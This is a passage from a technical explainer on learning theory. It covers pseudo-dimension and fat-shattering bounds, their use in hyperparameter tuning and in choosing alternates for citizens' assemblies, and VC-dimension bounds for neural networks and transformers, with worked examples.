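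This step also handles the regression loss. For any label y, the errors |f(x) − y| and |g(x) − y| differ by at most |f(x) − g(x)|. A cover for the rules is therefore also a cover for their losses, so we don't need to find the pseudo-dimension of the class of losses. The same approach works for squared error when predictions and labels lie between 0 and M, except that the losses can differ by up to 2M times as much as the predictions.

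Haussler carried out the proof with a relative measure of error, in which a gap counts for less when the averages themselves are large, and then converted the result to ordinary differences. For losses between 0 and M that have covers of the size above, the probability that some rule's training error is more than ε away from its risk is at most

8( (32eM/ε) ln(32eM/ε) )^d exp(−ε²m/(64M²)).

This is at most δ if

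m ≥ (64M²/ε²)( 2d ln(16eM/ε) + ln(8/δ) ).

Suppose the clinic's class has pseudo-dimension 10, and we want every rule's training error to be within 0.1 of its risk with 95% confidence. Then M = 1, d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The first factor is 6,400. In the second, 2d ln(16eM/ε) is about 121.5 and ln(8/δ) is about 5.1, so we need about 810,000 patients. Solving the probability bound for m directly, instead of using the simplified condition, lowers this to about 588,000.

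Later statements of the result have a better order. Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Provable Data-driven Projection Method for Quadratic Programming*, and Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function*, both give a sample size of order

(M²/ε²)( d + ln(1/δ) ).

For the clinic this expression is about 1,300, but it leaves out an unknown constant, so we can't use it to decide how many patients to recruit. The later formula does grow more slowly as ε shrinks. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the required number of examples by 100 in the later formula and by 136 in Haussler's. Both papers credit the later formula to Pollard's 1984 work, although the covering argument above leaves the factor ln(M/ε) in place.

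### A shorter route

Random thresholds also show directly why that logarithm can be removed. Each example xᵢ in the sample gets its own threshold tᵢ, drawn uniformly between 0 and M. The threshold rule answers 1 on the pair (xᵢ, tᵢ) when f(xᵢ) exceeds tᵢ, which for a given xᵢ has probability f(xᵢ)/M. The sample average of f, divided by M, is therefore the expected share of pairs on which the rule answers 1, with the expectation taken over the thresholds alone. The true mean of f, divided by M, is the probability that the rule answers 1 on a fresh pair.

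The gap for f is therefore M times an average, over random thresholds, of the gap for its threshold rule. The largest of several averages is never more than the average of the largest values. Hence

expected worst gap for F ≤ M × expected worst gap for the threshold class.

The right-hand side involves an ordinary 0/1 class of VC dimension d, so the earlier results apply to it. Chaining bounds the class's expected worst gap by a constant times √(d/m), so a sample size of order d/ε² suffices.

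The Rademacher form with Massart's lemma is worse in order but better for calculation. To use it for absolute errors, we need the threshold class of the losses. As we saw, the answers of the original threshold class on 2m pairs settle which of m errors exceed their thresholds, so the losses produce at most (2em/d)^d patterns. For d = 10, the two-sided margin is then

√( 20 ln(2em/10)/m ) + √( ln(2/δ)/2m ).

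At δ = 0.05, this bound falls to 0.1 at about 23,000 patients, compared with 810,000 for the covering argument. Most of the 810,000 is therefore due to the method of proof, as with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis inequality. Neither calculation gives a bound if the pseudo-dimension is infinite, so in that case we need the gap-sensitive version in the next section.

### Tuning hyperparameters

Much recent work with the pseudo-dimension is about choosing settings for algorithms. A hyperparameter is a setting fixed before training, such as the number α that controls how strongly ridge regression penalises large weights. Le and colleagues treat each value of α as a real-valued rule. The rule takes a whole problem, made up of a training set and a validation set, and returns the validation error of the model trained with that α. The learner sees m past problems, picks the α with the lowest average error,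 and uses it on future problems from the same source.

Only one number, α, is chosen here, but the sine rules show that a class with one parameter can still have infinite pseudo-dimension. The pseudo-dimension is finite only if the error depends on α in a sufficiently regular way. Training complicates this dependence, because changing α changes the best weights. *Sample complexity of data-driven tuning of model hyperparameters in neural networks* (Balcan, Nguyen and Sharma, 2025) gives an example with one weight w and performance wα − w³/3. The best weight is √α, so the best performance is (2/3)α^(3/2), which is not a polynomial in α even though the original formula was. The paper bounds the pseudo-dimension for a single hyperparameter by limiting how often the best performance can jump or change direction as α varies.

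Le and colleagues extend this to several hyperparameters, such as the two penalties of the elastic net, and to validation data separate from the training data. The earlier framework required the same data for training and validation, so validation could not measure performance on new data.

For a fixed problem and threshold r, Nguyen and Nguyen look for a procedure that decides whether the loss is at least r using only arithmetic and comparisons. Suppose the rule has n adjustable numbers, and the comparisons involve Λ different rational functions of them, each of degree at most Δ. A theorem of Bartlett, Indyk and Wagner then bounds the pseudo-dimension by a constant times n log(ΔΛ). Nguyen and Nguyen apply this theorem to learning a matrix that shrinks large optimisation problems to make them faster to solve.

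In these applications each example is an entire problem, so examples can be hard to obtain. The results also give orders of magnitude without constants. A bound is easier to use if the class is small and examples are very easy to obtain.

### Choosing alternates for a citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a panel of randomly selected people who meet for several days to discuss a policy question. The organisers set quotas for groups such as age bands and education levels so that the panel resembles the population. Some panellists drop out before the first meeting, more often young people and people with less education. Organisers therefore keep alternates on standby, but must choose them before knowing who will drop out.

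*Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of alternates as a learning problem. A rule is a set *A* of *a* alternates from a pool of *n* volunteers. Its input is the set of panellists who drop out, and its output is how far the panel still misses its quotas after the best available replacements from *A* are added. The ideal output is always 0, so the output is also the loss.

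A panel of 36 has 2^36 possible dropout sets, about 69 billion, which is too many to check one by one. But if panellists drop out independently with known probabilities, a computer can generate a random dropout set by using each panellist's probability to decide at random whether they drop out. The algorithm draws a sample of these sets and finds the alternates with the lowest average loss on it. Drawing more sets takes only computing time, although the optimisation becomes slower as the sample grows.

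The class contains at most C(n, a) rules, so its pseudo-dimension is at most log₂ C(n, a), which is of order a log n. Assos and colleagues construct pools for which the pseudo-dimension reaches this order, so the order can't be improved in general. If the quotas use only a few features, people with the same features are interchangeable, and a different bound applies, which doesn't depend on the size of the pool.

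Suppose we choose six alternates from 300 volunteers. There are about 9.6 × 10^11 possible choices, so the pseudo-dimension is at most 39. If we scale the loss to lie between 0 and 1 and set ε = 0.05, the loss of the chosen alternates will be within 0.1 of the best possible. With δ = 0.05, Haussler's formula requires about 13.6 million simulated dropout sets. Because the class is finite, we can instead use the finite-class bound, which requires only about 6,300. With 600 volunteers, it requires about 7,100.

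Here the pseudo-dimension explains why the sample size grows so slowly with the pool, but the older bound is tighter. The pseudo-dimension is essential when the class is infinite, as with the hyperparameters. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) uses it for another selection problem, choosing k targets for people to improve towards. For a fixed scale of improvement, that problem has a sample size of order (k ln k + ln(1/δ))/ε².

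Assos and colleagues used 300 simulated dropout sets in their experiments, after checking on one assembly how the loss changed with the sample size. For our pool of 300, the finite-class bound with 300 dropout sets gives an ε of 0.23, which is not vacuous but is too weak to justify that sample size by itself. On three US assemblies, with the dropout probabilities taken as known, the method needed only half as many alternates as panel members to do as well as having the entire pool on standby.

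The guarantee covers the error from simulating a limited number of dropout sets, but not errors in the dropout probabilities used in the simulation. Assos and colleagues estimated these probabilities from other assemblies, then tested the method on the people who actually dropped out of three assemblies. The method seemed to do best in one of them, the only one where the estimates matched the actual dropouts well. In the other two, a version that gave everyone the same dropout probability did better.

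The choice of loss affects how much such errors matter. If the loss is 0 when the alternates can fully restore the quotas and 1 when they can't, arbitrarily small errors in the probabilities can raise the expected loss by almost 1. With the real-valued loss, before scaling, errors of at most γ in each probability raise the expected loss by no more than 2γ times the number of groups that have quotas, apart from the sampling error ε. This bound applies when the organisers may bring in more replacements than there were dropouts.

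## Can rules be learned when the pseudo-dimension is infinite?

Yes, some classes with infinite pseudo-dimension can be learned. Suppose the researcher at the clinic believes that a higher blood concentration never lowers a patient's expected score, but doesn't know the shape of the relationship. A natural class is then the set of all non-decreasing rules with predictions between 0 and 1. Its pseudo-dimension is infinite, so the bounds based on pseudo-dimension are vacuous at every sample size. But a different way of counting already gives a non-vacuous guarantee with 1,000 patients.

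### Two classes with infinite pseudo-dimension

To show that the pseudo-dimension is infinite, take any m concentrations in increasing order and give them the thresholds 1/(2m), 3/(2m), 5/(2m) and so on. At the i-th concentration, let a rule output either (i − 1)/m, which is below the threshold, or i/m, which is above it. The higher output at one concentration equals the lower output at the next, so every combination of choices gives a non-decreasing rule. The class therefore produces all 2^m patterns of outputs above and below the thresholds.

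The steps of this staircase shrink as m grows. With 1,000 patients, "above" and "below" differ by only 0.001, while one point on the PHQ-9 is worth 0.037. The pseudo-dimension counts differences far too small to matter to the clinic.

Suppose we count a pattern only if each output is at least γ/2 above or below its threshold. For any two neighbouring concentrations, some rule must then be above the first threshold and below the second. Since the rule never decreases, the second threshold must be at least γ higher than the first. The m thresholds therefore span at least (m − 1)γ, and the outputs must extend at least γ/2 beyond them at each end. The outputs lie between 0 and 1, so m is at most 1/γ. The staircase reaches this limit, so the largest number of points is 1/γ, rounded down.

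*Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability* (Alon, Ben-David and colleagues, 1997) gives a second example. The class contains every function on the positive integers whose value at x lies between 0 and exp(−x). With thresholds of exp(−x)/2, it pseudo-shatters every finite set, because each output can be either 0 or exp(−x) regardless of the others. At gap γ, however, an input x is usable only if exp(−x) is at least γ, so x can be at most ln(1/γ). The largest set the class shatters at this gap therefore has ln(1/γ) points, rounded down.

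| Class | Gap 0.1 | Gap 0.01 | Gap 0.001 | Pseudo-dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constants | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight lines, cut off at 0 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Functions between 0 and exp(−x) | 2 | 4 | 6 | infinite |
| Non-decreasing functions | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | infinite |

For the non-decreasing rules, we can get a bound by rounding. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into k equal cells and replace each prediction with the midpoint of its cell. This changes no prediction by more than 1/(2k), and the rounded rule is still non-decreasing. On m patients, a rounded rule is determined by where it steps up, so there are at most N = C(m + k − 1, k − 1) different strings of predictions. Applying Massart's lemma to the absolute errors of these N strings, and allowing for the rounding, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ every non-decreasing rule satisfies

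risk ≤ training error + 1/k + √( 2 ln N/m ) + √( ln(1/δ)/2m ).

With 10,000 patients and k = 14, ln N is about 97. At δ = 0.05, the three added terms are 0.071, 0.139 and 0.012, which sum to 0.22. With 1,000 patients and k = 7, the total is 0.45.

Lecture notes from UC San Diego's *MATH 281C* state that at most exp(C/ε) non-decreasing functions can be more than ε apart from one another in root-mean-square distance, where C is a constant. This bound doesn't depend on the sample size, and chaining then reduces the margin further, to the best order, 1/√m, which is the same as for a class of finite pseudo-dimension.

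### The fat-shattering dimension

The fat-shattering dimension turns this way of counting into a general measure. A class F shatters the inputs x₁, …, xₘ at gap γ if there are fixed thresholds r₁, …, rₘ such that, for each of the 2^m patterns, some rule f in F has

f(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ + γ/2 wherever the pattern requires "above", and f(xᵢ) ≤ rᵢ − γ/2 wherever it requires "below".

The fat-shattering dimension at gap γ is the size of the largest set that F shatters at that gap. Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire introduced it to study how to learn probabilities, such as a patient's chance of having depression. Anthony and Bartlett note that closely related quantities appeared earlier in approximation theory, where Tikhomirov attributed them to Kolmogorov.

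Here γ is the total gap between the two sides. Most papers before 2026, and Anthony and Bartlett's textbook, instead require a clearance of γ on each side, for a total gap of 2γ, so their formulas contain 2γ where ours contain γ. For example, Alon and colleagues give the dimension of the exp(−x) class as ln(1/(2γ)), rounded down. Anthony and Bartlett show that functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] whose total movement up and down is at most V have dimension 1 + V/(2γ), rounded down. In our convention this becomes 1 + V/γ.

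A larger gap is a stricter requirement, so the dimension never increases as γ grows, and it never exceeds the pseudo-dimension. It approaches the pseudo-dimension as γ shrinks to 0, because F shatters any finite pseudo-shattered set at some positive gap. We can show this by moving each threshold halfway between the outputs on either side, as we did for the pseudo-dimension.

For 0/1 rules, the fat-shattering dimension equals the VC dimension at every gap up to 1. The gap also makes no difference for a class that contains every multiple of each of its rules, such as all straight lines without a cut-off, because multiplying the rules and thresholds by a large enough number widens any gap to the required size. The fat-shattering dimension is therefore useful mainly when outputs lie in a limited range.

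When the rules' values lie in a limited range, allowing a separate threshold for each input also matters less than it did for the pseudo-dimension. Thresholds between 0 and 1 can be sorted into a few narrow bands, one of which must contain a fair share of them. Alon and colleagues use this to show that, for a class with values between 0 and 1, the dimension at gap γ is at most about 2/γ times the dimension at gap γ/2 with a single common threshold. For non-decreasing rules, the dimension with a common threshold is only 1, because thresholding them at the same height leaves a class of cut-offs.

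### Uniform convergence requires a finite dimension at every gap

Alon and colleagues proved that, for a class with outputs between 0 and 1, sample averages converge to true means uniformly over all rules and all distributions if and only if the fat-shattering dimension is finite at every gap. The dimension may grow without limit as the gap shrinks.

One direction resembles the no-free-lunch argument. Suppose the dimension is infinite at gap γ. For any sample size m, the class then shatters a set much larger than m at that gap, and we can keep a large subset whose thresholds are nearly equal. If the points of this subset are equally likely, some rule is at least γ/2 below the thresholds on all the sampled points and at least γ/2 above them on the others. Its sample average is therefore almost γ below its true average, however large the sample is.

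For the other direction, the ghost-sample argument requires that the number of rules, counted on the real and ghost examples, grow more slowly than exponentially. Alon and colleagues round every output down to a grid with b values, and call two rounded rules separated if they differ by at least two grid steps at some input. They then generalise the Sauer-Shelah lemma to bound how many rules can be pairwise separated.

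Their proof counts the combinations of inputs and thresholds that a collection of separated rules shatters. However we pair up the rules, the two rules in each pair are separated at some input. In a large collection, many pairs share the same input x and the same two grid values there, i and j. The rules with value i at x form one group, and the rules with value j form another. Rules in the same group agree at x, so they must be separated elsewhere. If both groups shatter the same combination, the whole collection also shatters that combination with x added, using a threshold between i and j. The collection therefore shatters at least twice as many combinations as we can guarantee for one group alone.

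Each doubling requires a collection nb² times as large, where n is the number of inputs. If the class shatters no more than d points, there are fewer than

y = C(n, 1)b + C(n, 2)b² + … + C(n, d)b^d

combinations available, so there can't be more than about log₂ y doublings. The number of separated rules is therefore less than 2(nb²)^k, where k is log₂ y rounded up. Since k itself grows like d log n, this isn't a polynomial in n as in the Sauer-Shelah lemma. But its logarithm grows only like (log n)², which is still negligible compared with n, so the ghost-sample bound eventually goes to zero.

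The proof gives much larger sample sizes than necessary. To estimate the errors of the non-decreasing rules to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, putting the dimension into the 1997 formulas gives about 400 million patients. Counting the rounded rules directly, as we did above, gives about 137,000.

The result also answered a question that Kearns and Schapire had left open. They had shown that learning probabilities from 0/1 labels requires a finite dimension at every gap. Alon and colleagues proved that this condition is also sufficient, even in the agnostic setting with squared error. *Fat-Shattering and the Learnability of Real-Valued Functions* (Bartlett, Long and Williamson, 1994) gives the corresponding result for absolute error and also covers labels with added noise.

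### What a finite dimension at one gap guarantees

Some classes have a finite dimension only above a certain gap. For example, the class of all functions from the real line into the range from 0 to 0.1 shatters every finite set at gap 0.1 and nothing at any larger gap. A rule in this class can output 0 on the whole sample and 0.1 everywhere else, so uniform convergence holds only to within 0.1. But a learner that always predicts 0.05 has a risk within 0.05 of the best rule's. No learner can guarantee anything better, because the true values may be set to 0 or 0.1 by independent coin tosses.

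This suggests a general rule: a finite dimension at all gaps above γ should give uniform convergence to within γ, and agnostic learning to within γ/2. The no-free-lunch argument shows that neither γ nor γ/2 can be replaced by a smaller value when the dimension at gap γ is infinite. It took almost thirty years to prove that both can be achieved.

The constants in the 1997 proof give uniform convergence only to within 12γ. Bartlett and Long improved this to any value above 2γ in *Prediction, Learning, Uniform Convergence, and Scale-sensitive Dimensions* (1998, corrected in 2023), leaving a factor of 2 between the necessary and sufficient conditions. Long removed this factor for agnostic learning in *On Agnostic Learning with {0, ∗, 1}-Valued and Real-Valued Hypotheses* (2001). It remained for uniform convergence, and Anthony and Bartlett write in their textbook that Long conjectured it was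 unavoidable.

In May 2026, Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues refuted the conjecture in *Scale-Sensitive Shattering*. They proved that, for every class of bounded functions and every γ > 0, three conditions are equivalent:

- uniform convergence holds to within γ
- the class is agnostically learnable, under absolute error, to within γ/2
- the fat-shattering dimension is finite at every gap above γ

"To within γ" means that, for any ε > 0, a large enough sample brings the error below γ + ε.

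The factor of 2 in the earlier proofs comes from building the cover from rules that are more than γ apart. This gives a cover at distance γ, and so uniform convergence only to within 2γ. Choosing the cover directly can give a smaller distance. In the example above, two rules can differ by 0.1, but the constant function 0.05 is within 0.05 of every rule.

Aiyer and colleagues therefore build a cover directly, from functions that may lie outside the class. Suppose all outputs lie in an interval of length R. At each input, they give a rule the label 1 if its output is at least γ/2 above the middle of the interval, the label 0 if it is at least γ/2 below, and a blank otherwise. These partial labellings have VC dimension at most d, where d is the fat-shattering dimension at gap γ. By an earlier theorem, there is a list of at most n^(7d log n) complete labellings of n points such that each partial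 labelling agrees with one on the list at every point where the partial labelling isn't blank.

A complete labelling confines each output to an interval of length (R + γ)/2, because an output labelled 1 can't be more than γ/2 below the middle and an output labelled 0 can't be more than γ/2 above it. Repeating the step inside each new interval brings the length as close to γ as we like. With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the lengths are 1, 0.55, 0.325, 0.2125 and so on, approaching 0.1. The midpoints of the final intervals form a cover at a distance just over γ/2.

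For uniform convergence to within γ + ε, the resulting sample size is of order

(D/ε²) log²(D/ε²), where D = d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)

and d is now the dimension at gap γ + ε/16. The formula leaves out a constant, and Aiyer and colleagues don't claim that its order is the best possible. For ordinary agnostic learning to within ε, Bartlett and Long already had a sample size of order (d log²(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε², with d measured at gap 2ε/5. This has fewer logarithms, but it requires a finite dimension at a gap well below 2ε, the largest that the new theorem allows.

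Removing the factor of 2 also helped in evaluating generative models. We can measure a model's distance from the true distribution by the largest difference, over all functions in some class, between a function's mean under the model and its mean under the true distribution. Aiyer and colleagues show that we can estimate this distance from a sample of real data if the class has a finite dimension at every gap. Otherwise, we can still choose between two models so that the chosen one is at most three times as far from the truth as the other, up to a small error, but no method can guarantee a factor below 3. Their proof of this limit fails if uniform convergence holds only to within 2γ.

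### How large a cover must be

For 0/1 rules, the growth function is either bounded by a polynomial or equal to 2^m. Covering numbers follow a similar pattern, with an additional intermediate case. Let γ* be the critical gap, above which the fat-shattering dimension is finite and below which it is infinite. Aiyer and colleagues measure the distance between two functions by their largest difference across n inputs, rather than the average.

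| Distance of the cover | Logarithm of the covering number |
|---|---|
| Below γ*/2 | proportional to n |
| Above γ*/2, up to 2γ* | at most a constant times (log n)² |
| Above 2γ* | at most a constant times log n |

At a distance of exactly γ*/2, the answer depends on the class. The class of all functions with values between 0 and 0.1 has γ* = 0.1, and the constant function 0.05 covers it at distance 0.05. For another class with the same γ*, the logarithm of the covering number is at least of order n/log n.

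Alon and colleagues had conjectured that log n is enough at every distance for classes with uniform convergence, which are the classes with γ* = 0. The result in the last row of the table proves the conjecture. The non-decreasing rules are an example, since ln N in our rounding argument grows like (k − 1) ln m. For the general proof, Aiyer and colleagues show that a rule's outputs at a fixed number of well-chosen inputs are enough to reconstruct its outputs at all n inputs, to within the required distance. The number of possible reconstructions is then a polynomial in n.

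When γ* is positive, the (log n)² in the middle row can't be improved in general for distances between γ*/2 and γ*, apart from lower-order factors. For distances between γ* and 2γ*, nobody knows whether log n is enough. The best possible sample sizes at the optimal gap are also unknown, and so are the corresponding relationships for other measures of distance, such as the average difference.

### Learning without noise

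Everything so far has allowed for noise. Learning can be much easier in the realisable setting, where the labels are the exact outputs of some rule in the class.

For non-decreasing rules, the learner can predict a patient's output using the output of the nearest sampled patient with a lower concentration, or 0 if there is none. If each of m patients is predicted this way from the other m − 1, the errors are the steps between neighbouring outputs. These steps add up to at most 1, so the average error is at most 1/m. With 999 patients in the sample, the expected error on the next one is at most 0.001.

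Bartlett and Long prove a general version. If the class shatters at most d points at gap γ with a common threshold, some learner's expected error on the m-th example is at most d/m + γ/2. For each threshold on a fine grid, their learner guesses whether the new output is above it. It then predicts the fraction of thresholds for which it guessed "above". The original 1998 proof used binary search to locate the output, and other researchers later found an error in it. The bound on wrong guesses applies to a threshold fixed in advance, but the thresholds in a binary search depend on the example to be predicted. The corrected proof uses the whole grid and also reduces the first term from 2d/m to d/m.

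Even an infinite fat-shattering dimension does not rule out learning in this setting. Attias, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Learners for Realizable Regression*, discuss an example from the work of Bartlett, Long and Williamson. In a simple version, the inputs are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each rule has a string of bits b₀, b₁, b₂, … with finitely many ones. Its output at input j is

(3/4)bⱼ + (1/8)(b₀ + b₁/2 + b₂/4 + …).

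The second term is always below 1/4. The output is therefore at least 3/4 if bⱼ is 1 and below 1/4 if bⱼ is 0, so the class shatters every finite set at gap 1/2. But the second term is the same at every input and encodes the whole string of bits, so a single example reveals the entire rule. Suppose the learner sees the output 0.15625 at input 1. This is below 1/4, so b₁ = 0 and the output is just the second term. Multiplying by 8 gives 1.25, which is 1.01 in binary, so the bits are 1, 0, 1 followed by zeros.

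Noise destroys this code. In the agnostic setting, the equivalence that Aiyer and colleagues proved implies that no learner can guarantee a risk less than 1/4 above the best rule's. For 0/1 rules, by contrast, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, with or without noise.

Attias and colleagues found a dimension that determines learnability in the realisable setting. Take n inputs and a finite collection of the output strings that the class produces on them. Each string gives n tasks, in each of which one output is hidden and a learner must predict it from the others. The learner must make the same prediction for all strings in the collection that differ only in the hidden output. The one-inclusion graph dimension at accuracy γ is the largest n for which, on some n inputs and some such collection, every way of predicting has at least one string where it is off by more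 than γ in more than a third of the tasks.

A class is learnable in the realisable setting if and only if this dimension is finite for every γ between 0 and 1. In the example with the bits, any one output identifies the rule, so with two or more inputs the learner can always predict the missing output exactly, and the dimension is at most 1. The proof that a finite dimension is enough starts with a learner that is accurate to within γ on about two thirds of new examples. Training several copies of it on different parts of the sample and taking a weighted median of their predictions gives a more accurate learner.

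Empirical risk minimisation may still fail on a learnable class. Attias and colleagues show that it works, whichever of the rules that fit the sample it chooses, exactly when another measure, the graph dimension, is finite at every accuracy γ > 0. This dimension is the size of the largest set of points that can be given fixed target values so that, for every subset, some rule matches the targets exactly on the subset and misses them by more than γ on the rest of the set. In realisable regression, uniform convergence, learnability by every form of empirical risk minimisation and learnability by some learner are therefore three different properties.

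The one-inclusion graph dimension can be hard to calculate because its definition involves every possible way of predicting. Attias and colleagues propose a simpler candidate based on finite sets of output strings. For every string in such a set and every input, the set must contain another string that differs from it only at that input, and any two strings that differ at only one input must differ there by more than γ. They prove that if a class is learnable, then for each fixed γ there is a limit to how many inputs such sets can cover, and they conjecture that every class that meets this condition is learnable.

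## How are these dimensions computed for neural networks?

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers in it. It consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. The most common activation is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. If σ(z) stands for the larger of z and 0, a small network that reads a blood concentration x is

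f(x) = v₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + v₂σ(w₂x + b₂) + c.

Training adjusts the seven numbers v₁, v₂, w₁, w₂, b₁, b₂ and c. Each setting of these numbers gives one rule, "flag the patient if f(x) > 0", and the network's class is the set of all such rules. We write W for the number of parameters (weights and biases) and L for the number of layers, counting the output, so here W = 7 and L = 2. The sine rules have a single parameter and infinite VC dimension, so any bound on the VC dimension must depend on the form of the formula as well as on W.

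### Cutting up the parameter space

Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted the labellings that half-spaces can produce by treating each rule as a point and each patient as a hyperplane. The same approach works for networks, except that the boundary for each patient can be curved. We fix m patients, so their concentrations are constants and the network's parameters are the variables.

The output f(xⱼ) for a patient j is a piecewise polynomial in the parameters, because each ReLU can be on (its input is positive) or off. We can cut the parameter space into regions in which no unit switches between on and off for any patient. Inside one region, the output for each patient is a fixed polynomial. If both units are on for patient j, it is v₁(w₁xⱼ + b₁) + v₂(w₂xⱼ + b₂) + c, which has degree 2.

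To count the regions, and then the labellings inside each region, we need a theorem that Hugh Warren proved in 1968. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, use a slightly improved version. If M polynomials have degree at most D in n variables, with n no larger than M, their signs form at most

2(2eMD/n)^n

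different patterns. This is generous. Ten lines cut the plane into at most 56 regions, while the formula allows about 1,478. But for fixed n and D it grows only as a power of M, whereas the number of conceivable patterns is 2^M.

For the small network, the calculation has three steps.

1. The on/off choices depend on the signs of w₁xⱼ + b₁ and w₂xⱼ + b₂. These are 2m polynomials of degree 1 in four variables, so there are at most 2(em)^4 regions.
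2. Inside a region, the labels are the signs of m polynomials of degree 2 in seven variables, so there are at most 2(4em/7)^7 labellings.
3. Multiplying the two gives Π(m) ≤ 4(em)^4(4em/7)^7. If the network shatters m patients, this product must be at least 2^m. That holds at m = 82 and fails from m = 83 onwards, so the VC dimension is at most 82.

The true value is 3. The graph of f has at most two bends, so it has at most three straight pieces. To give four patients alternating labels, the pieces would have to go up, down and up again, or the reverse. They can't, because either one piece is flat or the middle slope is the sum of the outer two. So the network shatters no set of four patients, although it shatters any three. Its growth function is m² − m + 2, the same as for half-planes, while the bound in step 3 grows like m^11.

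Drawing the possible graphs is the better method for a network this small. Nobody can draw them for a network with many inputs and layers, but the region count gives nearly the right order in that case.

### What depth adds

In a deeper network, we repeat step 1 for each layer. The sum that enters a second-layer ReLU depends on the parameters of both layers, so the first layer's parameters contribute to the exponent again. If Wᵢ is the number of parameters in layers 1 to i, the exponents add up to W₁ + … + W_L, which is 4 + 7 = 11 in the small network and never more than LW. Solving for m adds a logarithmic factor, so the VC dimension is at most of order LW log W.

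Parameters near the input count more than those near the output, because more layers depend on them. Bartlett and colleagues say nobody had observed this before.

The bound is smaller for hard-threshold units, which output 1 if their sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Their outputs are constant inside a region, so the next layer's sums depend only on that layer's own parameters. Each parameter therefore enters the exponent only once, and the bound is of order W log W at any depth. Replacing the small network's two ReLUs with threshold units lowers its bound from 82 to 49 by the same calculation.

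If the activation is made of polynomial pieces of degree 2 or more, each layer can multiply the degree of the output. The logarithm of the degree then grows in proportion to L, which adds a term of order WL² to the bound.

| Activation function | VC dimension |
|---|---|
| Hard threshold | of order W log W |
| ReLU and other piecewise linear functions | between cWL log(W/L) and CWL log W |
| Piecewise polynomial, degree 2 or more | at least of order WL log(W/L), at most of order WL² + WL log W |

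Here c and C are constants that don't depend on the network. The two limits for ReLU networks have the same order unless L is almost as large as W, which doesn't happen in practice.

In 1995, Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum used Warren's theorem in another way, by writing the whole rule as a logical combination of polynomial inequalities. For the small network, two inequalities determine which units are on, and four more determine whether the output is positive in each of the four on/off cases. If a rule with k parameters needs s distinct inequalities of degree at most D, in the inputs and parameters together, the VC dimension is at most 2k log₂(8eDs). The small network has k = 7, s = 6 and D = 3, so its VC dimension is at most 120.

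This is weaker than 82, but the method applies to any rule that a computer can evaluate with a limited number of arithmetic operations and comparisons. That is why the work on hyperparameters relies on results of this type. For a ReLU network with W weights and U units, the number of inequalities is exponential in U, so its logarithm gives a bound of order WU. Bartlett and colleagues show that this order is the best possible in terms of W and U.

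### Storing labels in the digits of a weight

The lower bound for ReLU networks comes from a construction similar to the sine rules. A single sine rule can extract any digit of ω, but a ReLU network needs more layers to extract later digits.

Suppose we want a network that can give any labels to 10,000 inputs, arranged as 1,000 groups of ten. We store the ten labels of each group as the binary digits of one weight. The first layer selects the weight for the group, and the later layers read off its digits. For example, 0.101 in binary is 0.625, which is at least one half, so the first digit is 1. Doubling and subtracting that digit leaves 0.25, which is below one half, so the second digit is 0. Doubling again gives 0.5, so the third digit is 1. A few ReLUs with steep slopes can make each comparison.

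Bartlett and colleagues calculate that this network needs 1,322 parameters and 53 layers. Its VC dimension is at least 10,000, more than seven times the number of parameters.

The factor log(W/L) in the lower bound comes from reading several digits at a time, and this technique can't improve on it. To compute the last digit of an m-digit binary number, a network's output has to switch between 0 and 1 about 2^m times as the number increases. But a ReLU network with one input computes a piecewise linear function with a limited number of pieces, so m is at most a constant times L log(W/L).

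### From VC dimension to pseudo-dimension

The pseudo-dimension of a network is the VC dimension of its threshold class, whose rules take x and t and output 1 when f(x) > t and 0 otherwise. Achour, Foucault and colleagues (2022), in *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm*, use a well-known trick to represent this class with another network. We add t as an extra input and connect it directly to the output unit with one new weight u. The enlarged network computes f(x) + ut, and with u = −1 its output is positive exactly when f(x) > t. The 0/1 rules that the enlarged network can produce therefore include the threshold class, so the pseudo-dimension of the original network is at most the VC dimension of the enlarged one.

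The trick requires an output unit without an activation function and a connection that may skip layers. The enlarged network has W + 1 parameters instead of W, so the upper bounds in the table keep the same order. The lower bounds also hold for the pseudo-dimension, because it is never below the VC dimension.

The two dimensions can differ. Bartlett and colleagues write that they are equal for any fixed architecture, but the small network is a counterexample, with a VC dimension of 3 and a pseudo-dimension of at least 5. At concentrations 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the function σ(3.5 − x) + σ(x − 2.5) exactly matches the thresholds 2.5, 1.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.5. Small changes to its two slopes, its two bends and the constant c can move each of the five outputs above or below its threshold independently, which gives all 32 patterns. The upper bound of 82 still holds for the pseudo-dimension, because subtracting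 a fixed threshold from each output changes neither the number of polynomials nor their degree.

### Transformers

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, takes as input a sequence of T tokens (words or parts of words). In its attention layers, each position computes a score for every position it can draw information from, then takes a weighted average of their contents. In standard softmax attention, the weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. In hard attention, a simplification that theorists often study, only the highest-scoring positions get any weight.

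The VC dimension of a hard-attention transformer grows only logarithmically with the input length T, and the number of parameters doesn't depend on T at all. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) shows that with L layers and W parameters, the VC dimension is at most of order LW log(TW), and that some transformers reach order LW log(TW/L). For a transformer with a million parameters, lengthening the input from a thousand tokens to a million raises log(TW) by only a third.

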